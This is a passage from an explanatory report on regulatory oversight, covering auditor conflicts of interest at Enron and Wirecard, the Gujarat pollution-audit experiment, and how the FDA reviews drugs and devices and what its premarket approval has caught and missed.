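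Andersen did lack some of the information it needed. Its chief executive told Congress that Enron had withheld important information about Chewco. But Andersen also removed its own expert because Enron disliked his advice, and more documents wouldn't have solved that problem.

The consulting fees Enron paid Andersen help explain why the Sarbanes-Oxley Act limited such work, but the wider evidence that these fees corrupt audits is weaker than the Enron case suggests. In 2004 the accounting researchers William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz compared companies that had restated their accounts with similar companies that hadn't. They found no consistent link between restatements and the fees companies had paid their auditors for designing financial systems or for internal auditing. Dyck and colleagues found that Andersen's clients as a group were no worse than other auditors' clients,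 but they cite an earlier finding that clients of Andersen's Houston office managed their earnings more aggressively than clients of rival firms' offices there. This would make sense if the pressure falls mainly on local partners, whose careers may depend on one enormous client, while the firm as a whole can afford to lose it.

The German payments company Wirecard told its auditors that partner firms in Asia processed payments for it in countries where it had no licence, and that a trustee held the resulting profits in bank accounts for it. By the end, these accounts supposedly held €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the assets Wirecard claimed.

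The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that Ernst & Young, Wirecard's auditor, had failed for three years to get confirmation directly from the bank in Singapore that supposedly held much of the cash, although this was the obvious check. It relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard, who would have had to fabricate them if the money did not exist. Ernst & Young gave clean opinions on the accounts up to 2018.

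The *Financial Times* had been questioning Wirecard's accounts since 2015, and in 2019 it published allegations that drew on documents from a whistleblower in the Singapore office. Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against the journalists. Under pressure, Wirecard hired KPMG to investigate, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify the cash.

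By then the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. When Ernst & Young pressed those banks, they said the account documents were false. Wirecard collapsed within days. Ernst & Young correctly called it an elaborate fraud designed to deceive auditors, but confirming balances directly with banks is meant to catch clients who forge documents. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined the firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years.

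Ernst & Young could have uncovered the fraud without new legal powers by asking for direct confirmation each year and refusing a clean opinion if none came. The fraud survived because the auditors let the client decide what evidence they would see. Outsiders can't tell whether fear of losing the client made the auditors less insistent, and one case isn't enough to distinguish bad incentives from ordinary carelessness.

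### An experiment on who pays

Separating the two requires comparing auditors who work under different arrangements. One of the best comparisons comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, its most polluting factories have had to choose and pay private auditors, who measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator.

The system had strict rules on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for false reporting, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. That limit is much stricter than the American rule, which applies only to individual partners. But a factory could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors presumably never took them.

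Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the arrangement at about half of 473 factories, which they chose at random. The other factories carried on as before. For the chosen factories they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
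- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. The other factories paid 24,000 rupees on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the factories under the old arrangement. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported that the factory met the standard in 29% of readings.

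The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. More honest auditors don't fully explain the drop, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once in the second year, and those firms reported more violations under the new one.

Factories under the new arrangement also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

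The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. They argue that the parts depend on one another, since paying auditors from a central pool does little if the factory can still choose a lenient one, and a randomly assigned auditor could still take the fee and invent the readings. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

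Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. Pollution is unusually easy to re-check, because a second team can put a probe in the same chimney. Many of the figures in a company's accounts can't be re-measured this way, such as how much of next year's debts customers will fail to pay. American auditors face lawsuits, inspectors and the loss of a valuable reputation, so they probably report more honestly than Gujarat's auditors did and have less room to improve. In Gujarat, truthful reports changed the factories' behaviour because the regulator acted on them. It had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories in the year before the study.

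The conflict of interest does seem to exist in finance, though. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that judged the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Paying auditors independently would probably improve company audits somewhat, but nobody knows by how much. The case for independent re-checks is at least as good, since they would also catch an auditor who was merely careless. The PCAOB's inspections are no substitute, because its inspectors re-read the auditor's papers without checking the company again, whereas the re-checks in Gujarat involved taking new measurements at the chimney.

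### The expectations gap

Many people take a clean audit opinion to mean that a company is honest and financially sound, which goes well beyond the reasonable assurance that auditors promise. Accountants have called this difference the expectations gap since the 1970s, and people argue about it publicly whenever a company collapses soon after a clean audit.

In 1993 Brenda Porter, an accounting researcher in New Zealand, divided the gap between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors do into three parts. The first is expectations that no auditor could meet at a reasonable cost, such as a guarantee that every fraud will come to light. The second is reasonable expectations that the standards don't require auditors to meet. The third is auditors' failure to do what the standards already require. This account is more useful than treating the gap as just a misunderstanding that better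 public education could fix, as the profession sometimes does.

Each part needs a different remedy. An investor who loses money because a company with accurate accounts made a bad bet has no valid complaint against the auditor. An investor who wants to know how large an error the auditors were prepared to overlook is asking for something reasonable that American standards don't require. Wirecard's shareholders reasonably expected somebody to check that €1.9 billion existed, and auditing standards already required that check, so explaining the limits of an audit to them would not have fixed the problem.

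### In defence of auditing

A count of the frauds that auditors miss leaves out the frauds that audits deter. Nobody can observe deterred fraud directly, but the Gujarat factories cut their pollution when they faced more honest auditors, and finance directors probably sometimes respond the same way. Even a small effect could justify the cost. Dyck and colleagues estimate that fraud destroys about 1.6% of the value of American listed companies each year. On their 2004 figures, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would break even on its annual compliance costs of about $20 billion if it cut the share of large companies committing fraud from 10% to 9%, though they don't claim that it did.

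Auditors also correct errors before accounts are published, but the public normally can't see this work because it gets only the final version. In 2016 Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang used confidential Chinese records of companies' profits before and after the audit, and found that the auditors' changes made the figures more reliable on average. Most such corrections probably concern honest mistakes, but they still matter to lenders and shareholders, who lose the same amount whether a wrong figure was deliberate or accidental.

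There is also fairly good evidence that auditors do better work when someone inspects them. Some governments refused for years to let the PCAOB inspect accounting firms in their countries, even though these firms audited companies with shares listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux used these refusals in a 2016 study to compare auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. Auditors it could inspect more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had looked similar before inspections became possible. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that investors reacted more strongly to companies' profit announcements once the PCAOB had started inspecting their auditors, which suggests that investors trusted the numbers more.

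## How does the FDA reach into the development of a drug or device?

Unlike a financial auditor, the FDA gets involved years before a product is finished, so it can influence which tests a firm runs as well as check the results. Suppose a firm has invented a pill that might prevent second heart attacks. The firm would have to go through roughly these stages before it could sell the pill in the United States.

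### Before the first human dose

The firm starts with laboratory and animal studies, which show how the body absorbs the drug and which doses damage which organs. It doesn't need the FDA's permission for these, but it must have an investigational new drug application in effect before it can give the drug to a person. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* requires the firm to submit full tables of results from its animal safety studies, a description of how it makes the drug, and a plan, or protocol, for each trial. The firm must also name the people who concluded that a human trial would be reasonably safe and state where the FDA can inspect the records.

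The trial can begin without the FDA's express approval 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency orders a clinical hold. An ethics committee called an institutional review board must also approve the trial.

During a hold, no new patients may receive the drug, and patients already on it should normally stop. The FDA can order a hold by telephone and take up to 30 days to explain it in writing. Grounds for a hold include an unreasonable risk to participants, unqualified investigators and missing safety information. When the agency was writing these rules, one commenter wanted most holds to wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals. The agency replied in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that its reviewers have little time to decide whether a study should begin or continue. If holds had to wait for appeals, a sponsor could presumably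 finish a short trial before the appeals were decided.

### Phases 1 to 3

Human trials usually come in three phases, which can overlap:

- Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 people, who may be healthy volunteers. It shows how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises.
- Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients who have the disease. It gives early evidence on whether the drug works and reveals common short-term side effects.
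- Phase 3 usually involves several hundred to several thousand people, and provides most of the evidence on whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

The doctors who run a trial must immediately tell the sponsor about any serious adverse event. If the event is unexpected and there is evidence that the drug caused it, the sponsor has 15 days to tell the FDA, or seven if it was fatal or life-threatening. The sponsor also reports every year on who died and who dropped out because of an adverse event. It must send the FDA any significant change to a protocol before making it, unless the change is meant to remove an immediate danger. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) observe in *An FDA for AI?* that the regulator sees the trials and their results on roughly the same schedule as the firm, though in less detail.

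In Phase 1, the FDA mainly looks at safety. In Phases 2 and 3, it also looks at whether a trial is scientifically sound enough to support a decision, and it can put a trial on hold if its design clearly can't meet its objectives.

The most important discussion of design usually comes at the end of Phase 2, before the sponsor commits to an expensive Phase 3 trial. The sponsor sends its plans to the FDA at least a month before the meeting, where the two try to agree on the objectives and design of each study, and the FDA keeps minutes. If the sponsor then runs the trial as agreed, the FDA's rules require it to presume that the design is good enough for approval, unless there has since been a significant scientific development.

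The FDA's comments on a trial are officially advice unless the agency orders a hold. But the FDA will later judge the results, so a sponsor that ignores the advice risks spending years on a trial the agency won't accept.

### Why the sponsor has to fix the endpoint and sample size first

An endpoint is the outcome a trial measures. For the heart pill, it might be another heart attack or death within two years. Suppose this happens to 10% of patients on a placebo, and the firm hopes the pill will cut the rate to 7%. The trial needs enough patients to distinguish a real improvement from luck.

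Statisticians commonly design such a trial with a 5% significance level and 80% power. The 5% level means that if the pill does nothing, there is a 5% chance that the trial will find a significant difference anyway, split equally between results that favour the pill and results that favour the placebo. Power of 80% means that if the pill really does cut the rate to 7%, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. The standard approximation is:

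patients per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ (0.10 − 0.07)² ≈ 1,350

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% level and 80% power. The middle term measures how much patients' outcomes vary by chance, and the last is the square of the difference the firm hopes to find.

With 1,350 patients in each arm, the firm would expect about 135 events on the placebo and 95 on the pill. Chance typically shifts the measured difference by about 1.1 percentage points, so the measured difference must reach about 2.1 points to count as significant. If the true difference is 3 points, the trial has about an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. With half as many patients, the chance would fall to about 50%. If the pill cut the rate only to 8.5%, the trial would need about 5,850 patients in each arm to have the same 80% chance.

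A firm could much more easily make a useless pill look effective if it could choose its endpoint after seeing the data. Such a pill has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than a placebo on any one endpoint. If the firm measured ten unrelated endpoints and reported the best result, the chance of at least one false success would be 22%. If it instead checked a single endpoint up to five times at even intervals and stopped when the results looked good, the chance of a false success would rise from 2.5% to about 7%.

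Sponsors have to specify the endpoint, the number of patients and the analysis before they see the results. They can plan to look at the data early, for example to stop a trial in which patients are dying, but they have to adjust their statistical thresholds for the extra looks. Since the FDA already has the protocol, its reviewers can tell if the sponsor later departs from it.

### Re-analysing patients' data

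If Phase 3 goes well, the firm submits a new drug application (NDA). eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA* requires the firm to report every study of the drug that it sponsored, including controlled trials it abandoned, and any other relevant information it received from any source. A firm that ran five trials can't legally submit only the best two, and the FDA will often know about the others because it received their protocols.

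The application includes data on each patient in the main trials. It also includes the full case report form for every patient who died or who left a trial because of an adverse event, even those taking the placebo. The FDA can ask for more, and may extend its review if the firm takes longer than 30 days to reply.

The agency's statisticians use these data to repeat the main analyses. They check whether the firm used the endpoint it had promised and whether the result depends on a few hospitals. They also try different assumptions about patients with missing data. For instance, if patients stopped taking the heart pill because it made them ill, an analysis that left them out could make the pill look much better than it is.

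In the late 1970s, researchers reported that the drug sulfinpyrazone, sold as Anturane, greatly reduced sudden deaths among people who had survived a heart attack. FDA reviewers went through the deaths one by one and found problems that someone with only the published article could hardly have discovered. The agency's critique, which Robert Temple and Gordon Pledger published in 1980, showed that the researchers had classified causes of death unreliably and had excluded some deaths from the analysis, more of them among patients taking the drug. With those deaths included, the evidence was no longer convincing, and the FDA did not approve the drug for this use.

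### Inspecting trial sites and factories

Re-analyzing a trial's data won't reveal that a doctor invented the patients, so FDA inspectors visit some of the hospitals and clinics that ran the trials and compare the data they reported with medical charts, consent forms and laboratory records. The rules let inspectors see, copy and verify these records at reasonable times. Doctors can normally withhold patients' names, but not if the inspectors have reason to believe the cases or results aren't real.

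Inspectors can visit only a sample of sites, and tend to choose those that enrolled many patients or reported unusual results. If the FDA finds that an investigator repeatedly or deliberately submitted false information, it can bar that person from future trials. It then examines whether the applications that used the investigator's data still have enough evidence without that data.

Other inspectors check whether the factory can make the drug consistently. The FDA can also ask for samples, enough for its laboratories to run each test in the application three times. In May 2025 it said it would make more unannounced inspections of foreign factories, which had often received weeks of warning.

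These inspectors get closer to the original evidence than the PCAOB's do. They still can't repeat a trial the way the engineers in Gujarat repeated a chimney reading, so they mostly have to judge whether the records are genuine and consistent.

The FDA may refuse to approve a new drug application if the applicant did not give officials an adequate opportunity to inspect its facilities and relevant records, according to eCFR's *Refusal to approve an NDA*. It may also refuse if the application contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits a study without explanation.

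### The decision

When a decision is difficult, the FDA may consult an advisory committee made up mostly of outside doctors and scientists, sometimes with a patient representative. The committee discusses the evidence in public and usually votes, but the FDA doesn't have to follow its advice.

The FDA also reviews the label, which sets out the drug's approved use, dose and risks. The firm has to show which evidence in the application supports each statement. If the trials of the heart pill included only people who had already had a heart attack, the FDA would probably approve it only for them. Doctors could still prescribe it to other people, but the firm generally couldn't promote it for that use.

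The FDA aims to decide on most novel drugs within ten months of accepting the application for review, or six months for those it gives priority. It approves the drug if it finds that the benefits outweigh the risks for the proposed use. Otherwise it sends the firm a complete response letter. *Complete response letter to the applicant* (2012), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the letter to describe the specific deficiencies in the application. The firm can then fix them and resubmit the application, withdraw it, or ask for a hearing.

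For a long time the FDA kept most of these letters confidential, so investors had to rely on a company's own account of why its drug had failed to win approval. The agency began publishing them in large batches in 2025. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Complete Response Letters Dataset* (2026) reports that the FDA was still revising the database and its disclosure policy in September 2026.

### Medical devices

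The FDA divides devices into three classes by risk. Tongue depressors are in Class I, infusion pumps in Class II, and replacement heart valves in Class III. Riskier and more novel products face more tests, evaluation and monitoring, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of the FDA as a model for AI regulation.

Most Class III devices need premarket approval in the strict sense. The maker has to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trial data. The maker also needs the FDA's permission to start a trial that poses a significant risk. As with drugs, the agency reviews the data and can inspect trial sites and factories.

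The evidence for devices tends to differ from the evidence for drugs, however. Engineers can learn a lot about a heart valve by opening and closing it hundreds of millions of times in a machine, and a surgeon can't implant a placebo valve. Device makers also keep improving their products, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same. The maker generally needs FDA approval for a change that affects an approved device's safety or effectiveness.

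Most devices never go through this process. The FDA exempts most Class I devices from review before sale. Most Class II devices that need review go through a route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness.

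The FDA clears these devices rather than approving them, often without a clinical trial. It clears about 3,000 a year and gives original premarket approval to only a few dozen. Clearance saves much effort when a company makes a small change to a simple product, such as a thermometer. But a cleared device can serve as the predicate, or point of comparison, for the next one, so after several generations a device may have little in common with anything researchers have tested in patients.

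A third route, called De Novo, is for novel devices of low or moderate risk that have no suitable predicate. If the FDA grants the request, later devices can use the new device as their predicate.

### Predetermined change control plans

Software changes much faster than heart valves. A company that sells an AI program for detecting strokes on brain scans might want to retrain it every few months. The company would normally need a new submission to the FDA for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

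In December 2022 Congress let the agency accept a predetermined change control plan, in which a device maker and the FDA agree on certain future changes in advance. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled device software in December 2024, and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the maker intends to make, such as retraining the program to read images from another brand of scanner.
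- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the program, test it and release the update. It includes the results that the new version has to achieve.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

For example, the plan might require each new version to detect at least 90% of the strokes in a fresh set of scans without raising more false alarms than the old one. The company could release an update without asking the FDA again only if it fell within the plan and passed this test. An update that also looked for brain tumours would change the program's intended use, so it would need a new submission.

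The FDA therefore approves a procedure for producing future versions without having seen those versions. This works only if the maker can describe the changes precisely and has a reliable test for them. The maker runs the tests itself, and the FDA may not look at the results until it next inspects the company. Under quality rules that took effect in February 2026, FDA inspectors can read a device maker's internal audit reports and management reviews, which the old rules let companies withhold.

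### Why sponsors go along with it

Carpenter and Ezell attribute the FDA's leverage to the combination of required testing and a veto. Developers have reason to run the tests because the agency can refuse approval, and the agency uses the results to decide whether to refuse.

Suppose the heart pill's maker could earn $1 billion by selling it now, with evidence only from small early trials. A large trial would cost $100 million and have a 50% chance of success. Success would raise earnings to $1.2 billion, because more doctors would trust the pill, and failure would reduce them to nothing. The firm would expect to make $500 million after paying for the trial, so without regulation it would skip the trial and take the $1 billion. If the FDA won't let it sell the pill without the trial, the firm must choose between an expected $500 million and nothing, so it runs the trial.

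Carpenter and Ezell also argue, more generally, that the regulator probably demands stronger evidence before a launch than the firm would, so the firm tests more and follows the regulator's methods more closely than it otherwise would. They note that most of the cost of this kind of regulation comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. They don't judge whether the benefits are worth the cost.

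The veto also makes firms care about their reputation with the agency. A drug company usually earns the most from its newest products, partly because patents expire, so even a profitable firm depends on future approvals. If the FDA thinks well of a firm, the firm's next drug may have a better chance of approval and a shorter wait. A firm that misled the agency about one drug could therefore hurt the prospects of its other products in development.

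*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, also attributes the agency's power to its control over market entry. It adds that doctors and insurers provide a second check, because they can refuse to recommend or pay for a drug they think doesn't help. The study credits the FDA with creating much of the public's knowledge about how drugs work, since firms had less reason to do the research before they needed it for approval.

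Sponsors pay fees towards the cost of reviews, and the FDA has to account to them for its budget, which could give the industry some influence over the agency. This resembles the auditor's conflict of interest but is probably milder, since a sponsor pays the fee when it applies, whatever the FDA decides, and can't threaten to hire another reviewer.

### After approval

Even a large trial will miss rare side effects. If the heart pill causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 1,350 people has only about a 13% chance of including even one case. If a million people later take the pill, about 100 of them will have liver failure.

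The FDA keeps collecting evidence after a drug goes on sale. It can require the firm to run further trials. The firm must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning about them, and doctors and patients can report directly to the FDA. These reports can reveal a problem but not how common it is, because many cases go unreported. To estimate the rate, the FDA searches large collections of insurance and hospital records.

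If the FDA finds a problem, it can require a stronger warning on the label, restrict who may prescribe the drug, or take steps to withdraw approval. Firms often withdraw a dangerous drug themselves when the FDA asks. If they refuse, the agency normally has to offer them a hearing before it withdraws approval.

The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's power drops significantly after a product enters the market. In October 2020, for example, FDA staff proposed withdrawing approval of Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, because a large follow-up trial had found no benefit. The company contested the proposal, and the drug kept its approval until April 2023. A long dispute before approval costs the firm sales, but once a drug is approved, the firm can keep selling it while the dispute continues.

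### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The biggest recent change is in how many trials a new drug needs. The FDA traditionally wanted two convincing trials, usually from Phase 3. In February 2026 its commissioner and the head of its biologics centre, who have both since left those posts, announced that one would normally be enough if other evidence confirmed it (Prasad and Makary, 2026, in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). The law has allowed approval on this basis since 1997, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out, so the change is to the agency's default expectation. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that former senior FDA officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

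The FDA published draft guidance on the change in June and took comments until September 22. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the confirming evidence could come from trials in a related disease, similar drugs, patient registries or knowledge of how the drug works. The single trial would have to be especially persuasive.

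A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial at the usual threshold, but only a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. How much this matters depends on how many useless drugs get that far. Suppose that 1,000 drugs reach the final stage and 100 of them work:

| | Effective drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Useless share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial with 80% power | 80 | 22 or 23 | 22% |
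| Two such trials, both successful | 64 | Fewer than 1 | 1% |

The second trial screens out nearly all the useless drugs, but it also rejects 16 effective ones and takes a long time. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs worked, only about 3% of those that passed a single trial would be useless, and the case for a second trial would be much weaker.

Arnold & Porter explain that under the draft guidance, the FDA may want a stricter threshold when a drug seemed unlikely to work beforehand, and may accept a looser one when there is already strong evidence for it. The new policy could therefore work well if reviewers insist on good confirming evidence. If they accept any plausible explanation of how a drug works, they will probably approve more drugs that don't work.

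The draft is part of Operation TrialBlazer, a government effort to speed up American clinical research. The plan also includes a pilot programme to shorten the time before a drug's first human trial, clearer instructions on manufacturing data, and fewer unnecessary animal tests. In *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*, Bilodeau (2026) questions whether the plan will be enough for the United States to catch up with China.

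The FDA has made separate changes for rare diseases, where a sponsor may be unable to find 1,350 patients worldwide. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes draft guidance from February on therapies tailored to individual patients. In October the agency announced a broader framework for reviewing rare disease drugs, which one analyst thought would leave investors with less of a "guessing game" (Jensen (2026), in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*). In 2025 the agency also began giving selected companies vouchers that promised a decision within one or two months, but it has since shelved the programme, according to RAPS's *This Week*, a newsletter on drug regulation.

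The FDA has had trouble keeping its leaders and staff. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in 2026, and in November the White House withdrew its nominee to replace him. Late that month, Sara Brenner became acting commissioner, replacing another temporary head (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). The agency also has more than 1,000 open jobs after a mass departure of staff in 2025, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau 2026).

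A company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so a shortage of reviewers would mean longer waits. But a human trial can start after 30 days unless the agency objects, so there a shortage would more likely lead the FDA to let through a trial it should have stopped.

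## What has premarket approval caught, missed and cost?

A company seeking approval for a new drug has to show the FDA all its trials, but for decades it could choose which ones to publish. Comparing the FDA's files with the medical journals is therefore an unusually direct way to measure what a regulator learns from deep access.

### The antidepressant trials that doctors didn't see

Turner, Matthews and colleagues made this comparison in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008) for 12 antidepressants the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. They collected the agency's reviews of 74 trials, which involved 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for the same trials. The FDA judged each trial by the endpoint the company had fixed in advance. It might consider a trial questionable if the drug failed on that endpoint but did well on several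 secondary ones.

| FDA's judgement | Published, in line with the FDA | Published as a success, contrary to the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable (12 trials) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative (24 trials) | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read all the published articles would have thought that 48 of 51 trials, or 94%, had succeeded. The FDA judged that only 38 of 74, or 51%, had. In 11 articles, the researchers presented a disappointing trial as a success by highlighting some other result as if it had been the main one. In nine of those, they left out the planned main result altogether.

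The journals also made the drugs look more effective than they were. In the published trials, patients taking the drugs improved by an average of 0.41 standard deviations more than patients on a placebo, but in the FDA's full set of trials the difference was only 0.31. The drugs still had a modest benefit, but the overstatement matters to a doctor weighing that benefit against side effects. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held back the bad results or journals had rejected them.

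The FDA had this information when it approved the drugs, but most doctors didn't, so deep access improved the FDA's decisions but did little to improve anyone else's. For the eight older drugs, the researchers relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests.

Published reports of antidepressant trials have since become more accurate. An update with the same title by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Researchers had accurately reported 47% of the trials that weren't positive, up from 11% for the older drugs, and had exaggerated the drugs' benefits by half as much. New rules on registering trials and posting their results had come in between the two groups of drugs. However, the newer group had only 15 trials that weren't positive, and five of the eight that researchers hadn't reported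 accurately were of a single drug, vilazodone.

The FDA has rarely enforced the rules on posting results. It can fine late companies up to $10,000 a day, but by 2021 it had sent four notices and collected no fines (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026, *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*). In April 2026 the FDA's commissioner was still complaining that companies suppress unfavourable results "far too often" (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

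### Misconduct that stays in the inspectors' files

FDA inspectors sometimes find that the data behind a published trial are false. Seife (2015), in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*, gathered documents on 421 inspections that ended in the agency's worst rating. The documents mentioned about 600 trials, but the FDA had blacked out so much that he could identify only 101. He linked specific violations to 57 published trials, and in 22 of these the FDA had cited researchers for false information.

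The 57 trials produced 78 journal articles, and only three mentioned the problems. Inspectors had finished at least six months before publication for 59 of the articles, so late inspections usually weren't the reason for the omission. Seife found no later corrections or retractions that acknowledged the violations.

Some of these violations were serious. In a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, the FDA gave its worst rating to eight of 16 site inspections and decided that the entire study was unreliable, but the journal article did not mention any of this. In a chemotherapy trial, a researcher faked laboratory results to hide a patient's failing kidneys and liver, and the first dose killed the patient. The researcher went to prison, but the articles about the trial did not mention the fraud or the death.

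Seife could study only the cases the FDA had left readable, so his figures don't measure how common misconduct is. In 2013 about 2% of site inspections received the worst rating. The FDA typically excludes data from these sites when it judges a drug, so its decision may be sound even when the published article is misleading.

The same thing happens in Europe. Terré, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Concordance between European medicine agency good clinical practice inspections and medical literature*, looked at drugs that European regulators had refused or whose makers had withdrawn their applications. Of the 61 articles they found on inspected trials, one addressed the inspectors' findings. Regulators had doubted the reliability of the data for 26 of the articles, six of which had appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

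### How often the FDA says no

The FDA's best-known success was blocking thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly refused to clear it in 1960 and 1961 because she thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate.

The FDA fairly routinely refuses applications. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (2014) covers all 302 applications for new types of drug that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half at the first attempt and nearly three quarters in the end. Common problems included endpoints that didn't reflect a meaningful benefit to patients and uncertainty about the right dose. Of the applications from the 2024 financial year, the FDA approved 76% of priority ones and 68% of standard ones in the first round of review, according to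 preliminary figures.

These figures don't measure how many bad drugs the FDA stopped. They leave out the many drugs that companies abandon before applying, partly because they expect a refusal. But of the 151 drugs that the FDA initially turned down, 71 later won approval, typically after a further 14 months. If those drugs had worked all along, patients typically waited more than a year longer for them.

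### Harms that trials are too small to find

The heart pill causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. Even trials with 3,000 patients would probably miss a side effect that rare, since the chance of seeing no case is 0.9999^3,000, or about 74%. The firm would have to treat about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and it could easily mistake a single case for coincidence.

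A drug can also make a common illness more common, as happened with Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck began selling in 1999. In a later trial, about 1.5% of patients taking Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event each year, compared with 0.8% on a placebo. According to The Hospitalist, most trials that support an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. In a six-month trial with 500 patients in each arm, researchers would expect about four events on Vioxx and two on the placebo, a difference they could not distinguish from chance.

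A much larger trial did show a warning sign in 2000. It compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 patients. The published article reported 17 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx and four among those taking naproxen. Merck gave the FDA a fuller count, with 20 in the Vioxx group, but argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. The FDA could not order a new label on its own at the time, and it did not reach agreement with Merck on one until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after the placebo trial confirmed the danger. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

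The small trials before Vioxx's approval could hardly have detected this risk. But the FDA had strong evidence of it by the end of 2000 and acted slowly, so the failure was partly due to the agency's lack of power and urgency after approval.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and found that 71 of them, or 32%, later had a significant safety event. The typical drug in this group had been on sale for more than four years by then. The events included 61 new "boxed" warnings, the most prominent kind on a label, and 59 public safety notices, but only three withdrawals. Most of the 71 drugs remained worth having, so the FDA should not have rejected them all, but doctors had prescribed them for years without knowing about a serious risk.

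Congress responded to Vioxx in 2007 by letting the FDA require label changes and further safety studies. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, checked whether this helped, using 560 drugs approved between 2001 and 2019. The FDA took a safety action within five years for 21% of the drugs approved before the law took effect and 14% of those approved afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a real drop could mean either that the drugs were safer or that the agency was less watchful. When the FDA acted within five years, it acted sooner under the new law, after a median of 1.8 years instead of 3.1.

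### Studies that companies promise to do later

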